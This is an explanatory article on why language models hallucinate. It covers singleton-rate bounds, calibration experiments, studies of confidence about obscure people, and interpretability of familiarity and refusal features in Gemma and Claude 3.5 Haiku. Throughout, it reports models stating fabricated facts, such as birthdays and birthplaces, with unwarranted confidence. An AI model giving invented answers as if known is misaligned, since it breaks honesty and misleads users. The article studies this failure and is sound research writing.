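Removing one sentence at a time shows why singletons measure what is missing. The other nine sentences still give the person's birthday if the removed sentence was about Einstein or Curie, but not if it was about Edna Marsh or Piotr Lis. So in two cases out of ten, the removed sentence was about someone absent from the rest. This suggests that an eleventh sentence from the same source has about a 20% chance of being about someone new.

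Now suppose a model has memorised all four birthdays and is asked about people in the same proportions as the source mentions them. It answers 80% of the questions correctly. For the other 20%, it picks one of 365 dates at random and is wrong 364 times out of 365, so its overall error rate is 19.9%.

This model, which has perfect memory, gets Edna Marsh's birthday right. Its unavoidable errors are about other people, whom the text leaves out, and the number of singletons indicates how many of them there are. A real model will probably get Edna Marsh's birthday wrong as well, since the small models in Lu and Zhang's experiment rarely learned facts that appeared eight times or fewer. The theorem therefore gives the minimum error for a model with perfect memory, and real pretrained models can do much worse.

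The 20% is also an average over questions that mention people as often as the text does. The error rate is zero for Einstein and almost 100% for anyone the text never mentions, so a user who asks only about private individuals will see a rate much closer to 100%.

The formal version, which Kalai and colleagues call Theorem 3, holds with at least 99% probability:

err ≥ sr − 2/min|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

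Here sr is the singleton rate, N is the number of training examples, and min|E_c| is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, which is 364 for birthdays. The third term allows for bad luck in the sample. With ten sentences, that term is about 15, which makes the guarantee meaningless, so the small corpus only illustrates the logic. With a singleton rate of 20% and δ at zero, the minimum error rate is 7.7% for a million examples and 18.0% for a hundred million.

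Kalai and colleagues also prove a matching upper limit. A calibrated learner that memorises what it has seen and guesses evenly about the rest will be wrong at most 20.1% of the time after a hundred million examples. So nobody can prove a much higher minimum from these assumptions.

### Capitals, spelling and scholarly references

Country capitals appear often in training text, so their singleton rate is close to zero, and so is the minimum error rate. This removes the statistical reason for getting capitals wrong, though it doesn't prove that a model will get them right. In practice, models rarely get them wrong.

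Spelling is easy because English has patterns that carry over from one word to another, so a model can recognise "Greatings" as an error without having seen that mistake before. Since the model misclassifies few spellings, Theorem 1 doesn't require it to generate many errors. Kalai and Vempala call facts that follow from rules systematic, and facts like birthdays arbitrary. For example, a model can work out that 572 is less than 120,523, a systematic fact, even if nobody has written it down.

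Some errors aren't caused by missing facts. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered two or three in each of ten trials. Models process tokens instead of letters, which makes counting letters harder. DeepSeek's R1 model, which spells the word out first, counts correctly.

Kalai and Vempala say their theory gives no reason to expect invented scholarly references. Authors and publishers want people to find their work, so a paper's title usually appears on several web pages, and few titles should be singletons. Kalai and Vempala suggest limited model capacity as a possible cause instead. Smith and colleagues proposed a similar explanation, that errors in references come from interference between stored facts. Smith and colleagues' formula for recall is good evidence that rarity matters, but it isn't evidence for the singleton theorem.

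More text won't necessarily reduce the share of singletons. When mentions follow a power law, as they roughly did for the German flying aces, the fraction of names that appear exactly once often stays constant as the collection grows. Developers also remove duplicate documents before training, which can turn a fact that appeared several times into a singleton.

### What the argument assumes

The theorem assumes a simplified world in which each question has one correct answer, chosen at random and independently of every other answer, and only one way to write it. It also assumes that the training text contains no errors and that the questions come from the same distribution as that text. Kalai and colleagues expect that relaxing these last two assumptions would usually make the model's errors more common, which is reasonable, since false statements in the training text give a model more ways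 to be wrong.

Other differences between the real world and the theorem's simplified one could reduce errors. Kalai and Vempala point out that if people eat the same lunch every day, a model can learn the habit and guess correctly. Among facts about people, the theorem fits birthdays much better than nationalities, which a model can often guess from a name. Kalai and Vempala also say that real documents, which each contain many related facts, might lead to fewer errors than their one-fact documents.

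The argument also applies only to a pretrained model, before the further training that turns it into a chatbot. So we can't use it to predict the error rate of ChatGPT or Claude, and a chatbot whose error rate on birthdays is below the singleton rate wouldn't refute it.

### Why fabrication isn't inevitable

Both papers reject the claim that all language models must hallucinate, though the title *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* is easy to misread that way. Kalai and colleagues describe a simple system that would never invent facts because it would use only a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and reply "I don't know" to everything else.

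Such a system is consistent with the theorem because of δ. In the corpus of ten sentences, the source always gives a date and never says "I don't know", so 20% of the time, a model that abstains on unfamiliar names gives a reply that its source never gives. Theorem 3 subtracts δ from the singleton rate, which leaves a minimum of zero.

| Model | People in the corpus (80% of questions) | Everyone else (20%) | Error rate | δ |
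|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses | Correct date | Random date | 19.9% | 0 |
| Abstains | Correct date | "I don't know" | 0% | 0.20 |

Adding "I don't know" to the training text helps less than one might expect, because a calibrated model abstains only as often as its text does and still guesses on the remaining questions about unfamiliar people. Obituary writers don't state that they don't know when the person was born.

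Calibration here compares how often a model produces certain statements with how often they occur in text, which is a narrower meaning than in everyday discussion of confidence. The abstaining model is badly calibrated in this sense, but it is never overconfident, and it could still be perfectly reliable when asked how sure it is. Avoiding fabrication therefore makes the model a worse imitation of its training text, but most users lose nothing as a result.

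Developers already accept some loss of calibration. OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on a multiple-choice test, which Kalai and colleagues reproduce, show good calibration after pretraining and worse calibration after reinforcement learning. The calibration measure used there is different from δ, so the result illustrates the point only loosely. Whether later training teaches models to abstain depends on what developers reward, and most popular benchmarks reward guessing.

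### Experiments with controlled frequencies

Miao and Kearns (2026) made the first experimental test of the theory in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*. "Monofact" is Kalai and Vempala's word for a singleton fact. Miao and Kearns started with bigrams, very simple models that choose each item based only on the one before it. They trained these models on 10,000 film records sampled from the IMDb database, each listing an actor, co-star, film, director, genre and year. They set the share of singletons by changing how often records repeated. As that share rose from 0% to 100%, the share of generated records that were false rose roughly in a straight line from about 0% to about 50%.

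The false records didn't reach 100% because miscalibration, which the theory subtracts, rose along with the singletons. Miao and Kearns also tried to treat the bound as an exact formula, but the coefficients changed with the model's type and size and with the data. Their results support the direction of the relationship much better than any particular number.

The researchers then deliberately caused miscalibration by counting some training examples more than once. In bigram models trained on 5,000 records, counting 312 of them (about 6%) one extra time halved the false output in some cases. The effect disappeared when they repeated every record, because that restored the original proportions.

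For a more realistic test, they fine-tuned two sizes of T5 and two of GPT-2, both older language models, on 10,000 invented biographies. With the smaller T5 and a singleton rate of about 28%, repeating 5% of the examples ten times near the end of training cut false statements by roughly 40%. In the GPT-2 models, late repetition made false statements more common, and early repetition reduced them by only 8% to 10%. Most current chatbots have the same basic design as GPT-2, so the 8% to 10% reduction is probably the better guide.

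Even the larger reduction would do little for someone asking about an obscure person. Miao and Kearns counted false statements in text that the models wrote without being asked a question. In such text, repetition makes a model return more often to the facts it has learned best, so it writes less often about those it has learned poorly. When someone asks about Piotr Lis, the model can't switch to a more familiar subject. The researchers measured answers to direct questions separately. In the T5 experiment, these stayed about as accurate as before, while ordinary training would have continued to improve them slowly. The researchers also warn that a model might start to bring up the repeated facts where they don't belong.

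Miscalibration can also lead to more invented facts. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) studied a training method that adds noise to limit any single passage's influence on the model. They fine-tuned GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles, including 124 about AI topics, many of them newer than its pretraining text. They then asked for articles on those 124 topics. With ordinary fine-tuning, an automated version of FActScore found support for 37.7% of the statements. With the strictest privacy setting in this test, it found support for 31.6%, slightly below the 32.9% for a model that had never trained on the articles.

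The noise flattened the model's probabilities, moving probability from correct words to incorrect ones. Miao and Kearns did the opposite, concentrating probability on facts the model had learned. The theorem subtracts either kind of miscalibration from the minimum error rate, but the actual rate can still rise.

Ramesh and colleagues also found that a fact had to recur several times before a model trained in this way learned it at all. The method is meant to protect people who appear once in sensitive records. A model that hasn't memorised such people's details may still make up details about them.

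### Saying anything new

Miscalibration alone doesn't prevent fabrication. In *Innovation*, Das and Srivastava (2026) use Kalai and Vempala's framework to look for the simplest property that makes a model hallucinate. They propose innovation, which they define as the probability a model gives to statements outside its training data.

If all the training data are true, every false statement must be new, so a model that hallucinates also innovates. The converse needs two of Kalai and Vempala's assumptions, that true statements are rare and that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. Under these assumptions, Das and Srivastava show that a model that innovates also hallucinates with a probability of at least 1 − K/|U|, where K is the largest possible number of facts and |U| is the number of statements that don't appear in the training data. Because the converse holds only with high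 probability, they call innovation an "almost characterization" of hallucination.

A model that spreads its probability over many unseen statements will mostly produce false ones, because so few of them are true. If it concentrates its probability on a few statements instead, it has no way to pick the true ones. With 99% probability, the rate of hallucination is at least the rate of innovation multiplied by (1 − 100K/|U|). For birthdays, K/|U| is about 1/365 if most people are absent from the training data, so at least 73% of the probability that the model gives to new statements must fall on false ones.

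The earlier theorem left open whether a model could avoid hallucinating just by giving up calibration. This result shows that it must also stop making new claims, which the abstaining model does and the noisy models of Ramesh and colleagues don't. Das and Srivastava's bound also doesn't depend on the amount of training data. Under the weaker of Kalai and Vempala's two sets of assumptions, the earlier bound loses its force as the data grow, which might have suggested that enough data could eliminate the problem.

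Translating the result back into missing facts requires dividing by K + 1. With a million possible facts and 20% of the probability missing, the minimum hallucination rate is about 0.00002%. The result is informative about models whose rate of innovation is known, but it is almost useless for estimating how often a calibrated model will be wrong.

Their experiments are also limited. They trained simple word-sequence models on 2,350 short customer reviews and measured how much of the output was new. The two researchers and four language models then judged whether each new text could be a review. The share that failed closely followed the share that was new. However, this tests whether a text looks like a review, not whether it is true, so it would not detect a false but plausible birthday.

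Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, challenge the assumption that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. They point out that under this assumption a model could essentially never discover anything, because a new statement would almost always be false. Science has structure that makes some untested ideas much more plausible than others. The researchers trained models to propose chemical formulas and changes to DNA sequences, and tested them on answers from after the models' training data ended. Models trained on a higher share of singletons made more correct discoveries.

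One explanation is that singletons, facts that appear only once in the training data, encourage a model to make statements that go beyond that data. How often these new statements are true depends on the subject. If each plausible statement has a 50% chance of being true, the model makes, on average, one true statement for every false one. A guessed birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of being right, so the model gets one right for every 364 it gets wrong.

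## Are models really most confident about the people they know least?

People often say that chatbots are most confident when they know least. Taken literally, this means that a model's confidence rises as a person appears less often in its training data, so its confidence would be higher for a stranger's birthday than for Einstein's. A weaker claim is that confidence falls for less documented people, but more slowly than accuracy, so the gap between the two widens.

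Suppose a model correctly answers 90% of questions about famous people but only 20% of questions about obscure people. If its average confidence is 90% for the famous people and 95% for the obscure ones, it is literally more confident about the people it knows less. If its average confidence for the obscure people is 65% instead, that is no longer true, but the model is still overconfident about them by 45 percentage points.

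The evidence from answer probabilities goes against the literal claim and mostly supports the weaker one. The results for stated confidence are more mixed, and an answer's tone is only loosely related to whether it is right.

### Directors, singers and birthplaces

*Popular but Wrong* (Ni, Bi and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct study of popularity and answer probability. Using facts from Wikidata, the researchers asked six models for the director of a film (10,964 questions), the performer of a song (2,157) and the birthplace of a basketball player (13,309). The models were a GPT-3.5 version of ChatGPT, Llama 3 8B, Qwen2 7B and three sizes of Qwen2.5. The newest came out in September 2024, so the results are for models that are now more than two years old.

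The researchers measured popularity in three ways. Question popularity is the number of Wikipedia language editions that cover the film, song or player. Answer popularity is the same count for whatever the model named. Co-occurrence is the number of Wikipedia articles that mention both. They measured confidence as the average probability of the tokens in the answer.

Films were the best-known subjects and basketball players the least known. Each cell below gives accuracy, average confidence and the gap between them, in percent:

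| Model | Film directors | Song performers | Players' birthplaces |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 94.2 / 98.6 / 4.4 | 71.9 / 94.7 / 22.8 | 35.0 / 79.1 / 44.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | 71.5 / 90.4 / 18.9 | 36.4 / 79.0 / 42.6 | 13.4 / 60.1 / 46.7 |
| Qwen2 7B | 40.1 / 81.7 / 41.6 | 25.5 / 77.7 / 52.2 | 9.8 / 74.8 / 65.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 21.0 / 75.4 / 54.4 | 11.7 / 78.8 / 67.1 | 4.2 / 78.6 / 74.4 |

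The gap widens from left to right for every model, as the weaker claim predicts. But confidence is lower on basketball players than on films for five of the six models. The exception, Qwen2.5 7B, comes closest to fitting the literal claim, because its confidence was three points higher on players although it got only 4% of their birthplaces right.

The confidence figures are probably too high in absolute terms because they average the probabilities of the tokens in each answer. Suppose a model gives "Los" a probability of 10% and then "Angeles" a probability of 99%, since little else follows "Los" in a list of American cities. The probability of the whole answer is about 10%, but the average is about 55%.

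The questions in the three sets also cover different kinds of fact, so differences in confidence between the sets may not be due to popularity. A better test is whether confidence varies with popularity within each set. Ni and colleagues calculated rank correlations that remove the influence of the other two popularity measures. Across all answers, right and wrong, confidence rose with question popularity in all 15 combinations of model and set that they analysed. The correlations were small, from 0.04 to 0.26, but all were in the opposite direction to the literal claim that models are most confident about the people they know least.

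### Wrong answers that sound familiar

Ni and colleagues also report that about 40% to 70% of the models' wrong answers were more popular than the correct answer. For example, a model asked who directed a film may name a better-known director instead.

This evidence that models favour famous answers is weaker than it first appears. If wrong answers were picked at random from the same pool as the right ones, about half would be more popular than the right answer. For the five open models, the share on films and songs was close to that, between 44% and 64%. The directors ChatGPT wrongly named were much less famous than the real ones, with a median of 5 language editions against 21.

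For birthplaces, by contrast, 69% to 79% of the open models' wrong answers were more popular than the correct ones. When ChatGPT got a player's birthplace wrong, it tended to name a big city. Its wrong cities had a median of 186 language editions, compared with 75 for the correct ones, and its 8,667 wrong answers named only about 1,150 different places.

On films and songs, every model's confidence in a wrong answer rose with how often that answer co-occurred with the film or song, with correlations from 0.14 to 0.66. For instance, a model that names a film's producer as its director has probably seen the film and the producer mentioned together many times. Confidence usually rose with the popularity of the wrong answer too, though not for ChatGPT.

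The pattern changes for basketball players, the closest these data come to obscure people. Co-occurrence had almost no relation to confidence in wrong answers (−0.10 to 0.04), and the city's popularity had no consistent relation to it. Ni and colleagues suggest that players and cities appear together too rarely for the count to matter, typically in a single article, and that nearly all the cities are famous. Only the player's own popularity predicted confidence in all three models they analysed, at about 0.16. The models were therefore slightly less sure of a wrong birthplace when the player was less known, which is again the reverse of the literal claim.

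These results are correlations, based on Wikipedia rather than on the models' training text. The players aren't very obscure either. Even those whose birthplaces ChatGPT got wrong had pages in a median of seven languages.

### Correcting confidence with popularity

If popularity is related to overconfidence, popularity data might help correct the overconfidence. Ni and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict whether an answer was right from the model's confidence and the three popularity measures. They trained it on half of the answers and tested it on the other half. Averaged over models and question sets, expected calibration error fell from 0.356 to 0.050, and average confidence in wrong answers fell from 0.765 to 0.254.

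Popularity accounts for little of the first of those improvements. A network of the same design, given only the model's confidence and no popularity measures, reduced the error to 0.052. If a model is right 10% of the time when its confidence is 75%, relabelling 75% as 10% removes the calibration error, but it doesn't help anyone tell the right answers from the wrong ones.

Popularity does help tell right answers from wrong ones. Given one of each at random, the network scored the right answer higher 84% of the time using confidence alone, and 88% of the time when it also used co-occurrence. The benefit was smallest for the least-known subjects. With all three measures, the share of answers the method correctly classified as right or wrong rose from 82% to 91% on films, but only from 69% to 72% on basketball players. The method has little popularity data to use for someone who hardly appears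 in Wikipedia.

### When the wrong option is famous

A multiple-choice study seems to show a much larger failure. In *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options*, Abdallah, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 22 open models questions with one correct answer and three wrong ones, and varied how famous the wrong ones were. They scored fame from 0 to 1 using Wikipedia page views, and measured confidence as the probability the model assigned to the option it chose. Average confidence was between 0.54 and 0.59 for obscure, middling and famous choices, but accuracy was 0.45 for obscure choices and 0.03 for famous ones.

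Accuracy falls largely because of how the test is designed. In the "popular trap" version, all three wrong options are more famous than the correct answer. The correct answers are also mostly obscure. In MuSiQue, the question set with the most detailed results, only 4% of correct answers score above 0.7, the cut-off for a famous option. A model that picks a famous option in this test is therefore almost certain to be wrong.

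The models' overall accuracy also changed less than you might expect from the 0.03. Llama 3 8B got 44.9% of the MuSiQue questions right with randomly chosen wrong options and 45.5% in the popular trap. Newer models lost some accuracy, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 falling from 65.1% to 58.7% and Gemini 2.5 Pro from 62.8% to 55.4%.

The confidence result is more informative, because the study's design allowed confidence to fall. It stayed level even where the models were nearly always wrong. But the study varied the fame of the answer, not the fame of the person in the question, so it doesn't directly test the claim about obscure people. The result best matches the wrong birthplaces, where models name a famous city instead of a little-known town.

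### Asking the same question several times

One way to learn more about a model's uncertainty is to ask a question repeatedly and see whether the answer changes. Chauhan (2026), in *DECK*, combined this with token-level confidence to sort errors into four types, whose initials give the study its name:

| | Different answers each time | Same answer each time |
|---|---|---|
| High confidence | Drift | Entrenched |
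| Low confidence | Confabulation | Knotted |

If models were most confident about the people they know least, obscure subjects would fall mostly in the top row. Chauhan tested Llama 3 8B, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 500 questions from PopQA, including 115 about subjects with at most 100 page views a month and 45 about subjects with at least 10,000. Confabulation was the most common type for the rare subjects, at 50% for Llama and 38% for each of the other two. Entrenched answers made up 13% for Llama, 30% for GPT-4o and 31% for Gemini.

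Adding up the top row gives the share of each model's answers that were high-confidence. For Llama, this was 89% for popular subjects and 22% for rare ones. For GPT-4o it was 82% and 50%, and for Gemini 69% and 43%. All three models were less confident about rare subjects, though GPT-4o still gave a high-confidence answer about them half the time.

These percentages cover all answers, including correct ones, so a correct and consistent answer about a famous person counts as "Entrenched". The samples are also small. Chauhan set the line between high and low confidence separately for each model, at the point that best divided right answers from wrong ones, so "high" is relative to the model. For Llama and Gemini, Chauhan measured confidence as the probability the model gave to its answer being true, which isn't quite the same as the probability of the answer's words.

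Chauhan attributes some of the entrenched answers about rare subjects to the kind of guessing that Mallen and colleagues described, in which a model gives the most common answer to a question such as "What is X's occupation?" If the model answers "politician" every time, with high probability, then repeating the question or checking the answer's probability won't reveal that it is guessing.

Chauhan also asked 500 questions that have no known answer. Between 88% and 93% of responses were confident fabrications, and token-level measures were no better than chance at distinguishing them from the rest. A lack of knowledge doesn't reliably lower a model's confidence, even if it usually does for obscure subjects.

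### Perplexity and the effect of chatbot training

Some researchers measure uncertainty by perplexity, which is 1 divided by the geometric mean of the token probabilities. The three-token answer from the first section, with a geometric mean of 0.71, has a perplexity of 1.4. Higher perplexity means the model assigns lower probabilities to the tokens in the text.

*TailNLG* (Draetta, Oliverio and colleagues, 2026) compared well-known entities with long-tail ones, which have few facts in Wikidata and a Wikipedia page in only one of English, Italian and Spanish. The names of the long-tail entities had higher perplexity overall. This is almost inevitable, because models tend to assign low probability to names that rarely appear in their training text.

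The researchers then gave the models facts about each entity and asked them to write the facts out as sentences. In English, with Llama 3.1 8B, the perplexity of these sentences was 93 for long-tail entities and 59 for well-known ones. With Qwen2.5 7B, it was 134 and 98. Gemma 3 12B showed the opposite pattern, with 330 and 397, and did so in Italian and Spanish too. Since the models already had the facts, these figures reflect unfamiliar names and wording more than doubt about what is true, so they are only weak evidence against the literal claim.

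Training a model to be a chatbot appears to make it less likely to assign low probability to its guesses. *The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five open models on 22,267 factual questions before and after this training. The pretrained models gave near-certain wrong answers, those whose tokens had a geometric mean probability of at least 95%, to 0.2% to 0.5% of the questions. The chatbot versions did so on 2.5% to 9.3%. For Mistral Nemo, expected calibration error rose from 0.017 to 0.264. OpenAI similarly found that GPT-4 was well calibrated after pretraining but less so after chatbot training.

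The researchers put the increase in near-certain errors at 10 to 35 times. It is clearer that these errors increased than by how much, because some counts differ between the paper's tables. The pretrained Llama 3.1 8B, for example, has 38 near-certain errors in one table and 63 in another.

Near-certain errors were most common for subjects with between 10 and 10,000 page views a month, not for the most obscure subjects. This may be because a model needs some related knowledge to make a confident mistake. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) reports that in Llama 3 8B, errors that resemble real recall inside the model made up 14% of answers about the most viewed subjects but only 1% about the least viewed. A model may therefore be more likely to make this kind of error about a half-familiar name than about a completely unknown one.

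### What models report when asked how sure they are

Models also usually state lower confidence about obscure subjects, but the adjustment is crude. In *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026), models tended to rate their confidence at 5 for famous entities and 3 for obscure ones. Among the obscure entities, the ratings had no relation to popularity (a correlation of −0.005) and only a weak one to whether the model knew the fact (0.13). GPT-4o's ratings followed fame more closely than knowledge, while Claude's followed both about equally. A high rating from GPT-4o may therefore partly reflect the name's fame rather than knowledge of the fact.

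In some settings, models' stated confidence barely falls even when their accuracy does. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) asked models to recommend Amazon products and checked whether the products existed in the catalogue. The share that existed was lower for users looking for the least popular items than for users looking for popular ones, falling from 52% to 28% for Mistral and from 50% to 40% for Claude. Average confidence hardly changed, though this study tested products rather than people.

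*Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) provides the best support for the literal claim. In the four families of open models it tested, stated confidence was moderate for correct answers and high for fabrications, so high confidence was a sign of error. When a correct answer and a fabrication were picked at random, the correct one had the higher confidence only 28% to 36% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

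But that study compared true answers with fabricated ones, not famous people with obscure ones. Models can be more confident in their fabrications than in their correct answers even if their confidence doesn't rise steadily as people become less documented. The result also conflicts with studies that found stated confidence uninformative, possibly because they asked different questions.

Lack of knowledge could plausibly raise a model's stated confidence by making it more likely to accept any answer it is shown. *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (2025) gave Qwen3-8B ten candidate answers to each question, one at a time, and asked whether each was correct. A well-calibrated model should accept about one of the ten when it can identify the answer and almost none when it can't. Instead, Qwen's total confidence across the ten tended to be higher on questions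 it got wrong. Such a model may agree with a suggested birthday for an obscure person, then agree with a different date.

*Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) offers similar evidence. When the researchers replaced the correct answer with a plausible wrong one, the parts of the model that produce stated confidence behaved much the same. Stated confidence depended on which answer the model had selected and very little on whether that answer was true.

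A model's stated confidence can also be far higher than its token probabilities. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) measured both on the same questions and found that stated confidence was 25 to 60 percentage points higher. In the worst cases, the model stated high confidence even though its probabilities were spread out, which indicates uncertainty.

### The version that survives

In nearly all of this evidence, models give lower probabilities to answers about little-known subjects. The exceptions are a three-point rise in one small model and Gemma's perplexity. One study finds the highest stated confidence on fabrications, but none of the studies shows stated confidence rising as people become more obscure.

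The weaker claim is much better supported. In the table above, ChatGPT's accuracy was 59 points lower on basketball players than on films, but its confidence was only 20 points lower. Somewhat newer models show a similar problem. On PopQA, *I-CALM* (2026) found that GPT-5 mini and GPT-4o mini were both worse calibrated on rare facts than on common ones, and gave more false answers. (Here "rare" refers to the popularity of the correct answer.)

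The gap needn't widen for every model. *Beyond Questions* (2026) compared what models could recall about entities with many and few facts in Wikidata. GPT-5.4 recalled less about the least documented entities than about the best documented (34% against 47%), but its statements about them were slightly more accurate (69% against 62%). DeepSeek V3.2 also recalled less about obscure entities, and its statements about them were less accurate. A model can avoid much of the problem by making fewer claims about entities it has learned little about.

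Some of the newest models may even be underconfident. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI* (2026) tested whether models could name the author of a text. Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 were right more often than their stated confidence implied, while DeepSeek V4.1 Flash averaged 43% confidence and was right 5% of the time. Recognising an author's style is a different task from recalling a birthday, so this mainly shows that overconfidence varies widely between current models.

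The gap may not keep widening for people who have no Wikipedia or Wikidata entry. A model's confidence might keep falling for people its training text never mentions, or it might level off once the model relies entirely on general patterns.

### Why the answer still sounds certain

Readers mostly judge a model's confidence by its tone, which reveals little. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) measures the mismatch between tone and confidence by comparing how decisively an answer states something with how often the model's other answers to the same question are compatible with it. By this measure, the three contradictory birthdays DeepSeek-V3 gave for Kalai were about as unfaithful as possible.

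*Wrong with Confidence* (2026) found that models hedged, with words such as "probably" or "I think", in 25% of their wrong answers and 11% of their right ones. Hedged answers were wrong more often than unhedged ones (64% compared with 40%), but a reader who trusted every unhedged answer would still often be misled.

The main reason is that a model's probabilities don't appear in the text it produces. Suppose a model gives 3 July a 2% probability of being the birthday of Piotr Lis, the invented man from the previous section, and gives every other date a lower one. If the software always picks the most likely option, the model answers "3 July". It would state Einstein's birthday in the same form, though the probability there might be 99%. To express doubt, the model would have to give a higher probability to words like "I'm not sure" than to a date.

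*Internal Knowledge Without External Expression* (2026) shows this separation in older models without chatbot training. GPT-2 XL's perplexity was about 2.5 times as high for invented history as for real history, meaning it assigned the invented text lower probability. Yet it expressed no more uncertainty when asked about unfamiliar things than about familiar ones. Japanese models trained on Wikipedia hedged less than 1% of the time, even when asked about time machines, because encyclopedias rarely use hedging language.

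Later training can teach a model to hedge, but the same hedge may not always signal the same confidence. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) found that a given expression corresponded to quite different levels of internal confidence in different sets of questions. A model that says "probably" about both a famous footballer and a local councillor may therefore have very different confidence in the two claims.

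A confident answer can also rest on an unstated guess about whom the question means. *Wrong with Confidence* included questions that left out who or what they were about. Models answered 471 of these, but they stated what they had assumed or mentioned that something was missing in only 27 cases. About half of the answers were wrong. Someone who asks about a private individual with a common name could therefore get a confident answer about someone else.

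## What inside a model decides whether it answers or declines?

A model may state an invented person's birthday as confidently as Einstein's, but its internal activity differs between the two names before it starts to answer. This difference is a familiarity signal, which indicates whether the name is known to the model. In models that have learned to decline, the signal helps determine whether they answer. But it tracks recognition of the name much better than knowledge of the facts, so a model can recognise someone and answer even when it lacks the fact in question.

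### Directions for known and unknown names

A language model passes text through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a long list of numbers for every token, called the token's activations, which hold what the model has computed about that token so far. The individual numbers are hard to interpret because each helps to represent many unrelated things.

A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites this list in a more readable form. It expands the list into thousands of features, nearly all of them zero at any moment, and then rebuilds the original list from the few that are active. Its training penalises both errors in the rebuilt list and the number of active features:

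loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (number of active features)

Here x is the original list, x̂ is the rebuilt one, and λ sets the penalty for each active feature. Because the network can use only a few features at a time, each tends to stand for one recognisable thing. Each feature also has a direction, the fixed pattern of numbers it contributes to the rebuilt list when active.

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, used this tool to look for a familiarity signal in Gemma 2, a family of open models from Google. They asked the versions with 2 and 9 billion parameters for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and as unknown if it got everything wrong, and discarded the rest. They scored each feature by the share of known names on which it was active minus the share of unknown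 names, or the reverse. To find features that worked across all four types of entity, they ranked each feature by its lowest score among the types.

The best features worked for all four types. One "known" feature was active for LeBron James and for the Beatles song "Yellow Submarine". Its "unknown" counterpart was active for Wilson Brown, an invented player, for "Turquoise Submarine", and for the misspelt name "Michael Joordan". In the smaller model, the scores peaked around the ninth of 26 layers, so the distinction between known and unknown names appears well before the model produces an answer. The researchers also tested the models on 283 song titles released after their training data ended. The "unknown" features were active more often on these real titles, which is some evidence that they don't just respond to odd-looking names.

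To test whether these features affect behaviour, the researchers steered the chat version of the model by adding a feature's direction, d, to the activations at the name and at the end of the question:

new activations = x + αd

The number α sets how strongly a direction is added. With no direction added, the 2-billion-parameter model declined some of 100 questions about unknown entities. Adding the "unknown" direction made it decline nearly all of them, as well as a question about a well-known player. Adding the "known" direction reduced refusals only slightly, but in one example it led the model to make up an answer about Wilson Brown where the unmodified model had declined.

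These pushes were about twice as large as the activations, so they may show what a feature can do under extreme conditions more than what it normally does. In a second, more convincing experiment, the researchers changed the model's weights so that no part of it could write in the "unknown" direction, and refusals fell sharply. Steering had smaller effects in the 9-billion-parameter model and in Llama 3.1 8B.

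### Why a chatbot uses a signal from pretraining

The sparse autoencoders were trained on the base version of Gemma, which had been pretrained but not trained to decline questions. Their features still controlled refusals in the chat version. Ferrando and colleagues take this as evidence that chat training reuses a mechanism already present in the base model.

Pretraining favors such a mechanism because a model best predicts a known person's birthplace by recalling it, but does better with an unknown person's by relying on general patterns. Recall happens in roughly three steps. Early layers gather the parts of a name onto its last token, and the next layers add facts about the person. Later layers then copy the relevant fact to the place where the answer begins, using attention heads, which are components that move information from one token to another.

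Ferrando and colleagues found that these heads attend more to known names than to unknown ones. Adding the "unknown" direction reduced their attention even to famous names. The signal therefore already affects recall in the base model, before anyone trains it to decline. Google then added examples that encourage refusals to Gemma's chat training, and training can presumably connect an existing signal to a new response more easily than it can build a second signal.

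The signal has much less influence on how the model answers questions about its own knowledge. When the researchers asked Gemma whether it was sure it knew a given entity, it leaned towards "yes" even for unknown ones, and steering changed this only slightly. This may be one reason why a model's stated confidence is a poor guide to what it knows.

### Declining by default

In March 2025, researchers at Anthropic published a more detailed account of how Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models, declines to answer. Their method, described in *Circuit Tracing*, builds a "replacement model" that imitates the original but has more interpretable parts. They can then graph which features contribute to an output and which suppress it.

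The first test used an invented name, Michael Batkin. Given an unfinished sentence about which sport Batkin plays, outside the chat format, Haiku completed it with "pickleball". Asked the same thing as a chat question, Haiku apologised and declined to name a sport.

The graph for the chat question showed two competing pathways. Features for sports pushed the model towards naming a sport, but a group of "can't answer" features pushed it more strongly towards apologising, and the model apologised. The chat format itself activates the "can't answer" features, so they are active by default for any question a user asks. Features for unfamiliar names strengthen them.

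To answer a question, the model therefore has to suppress its default refusal. When the researchers asked about the basketball player Michael Jordan, features specific to Jordan activated more general "known entity" and "known answer" features. These inhibited the "can't answer" features, and Haiku answered "Basketball".

The researchers tested this account by changing the activity of these features. When they activated the "known answer" features during the question about Batkin, Haiku named a seemingly random sport, such as chess. When they inhibited those features during the question about Jordan, it sometimes gave a doubtful reply, such as "Hypothetical". Under this account, activating the "unknown name" features should have made Haiku decline the question about Jordan, but it didn't. The interventions also had to be large compared with normal activity, and the researchers concluded that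 they had found only part of the mechanism.

An undated forum post, *entity recognition feature steering in gemma 2 2b*, reports a partial replication in the base version of Gemma. Its author took the 4,697 features that were active for Jordan but not for Batkin and added them to the sentence about Batkin at twice their usual strength. The probability of "basketball" rose from 3.4% to 12.5%, making it the most likely word. At five times the usual strength, the probability fell to 1.6% and the predictions stopped making sense.

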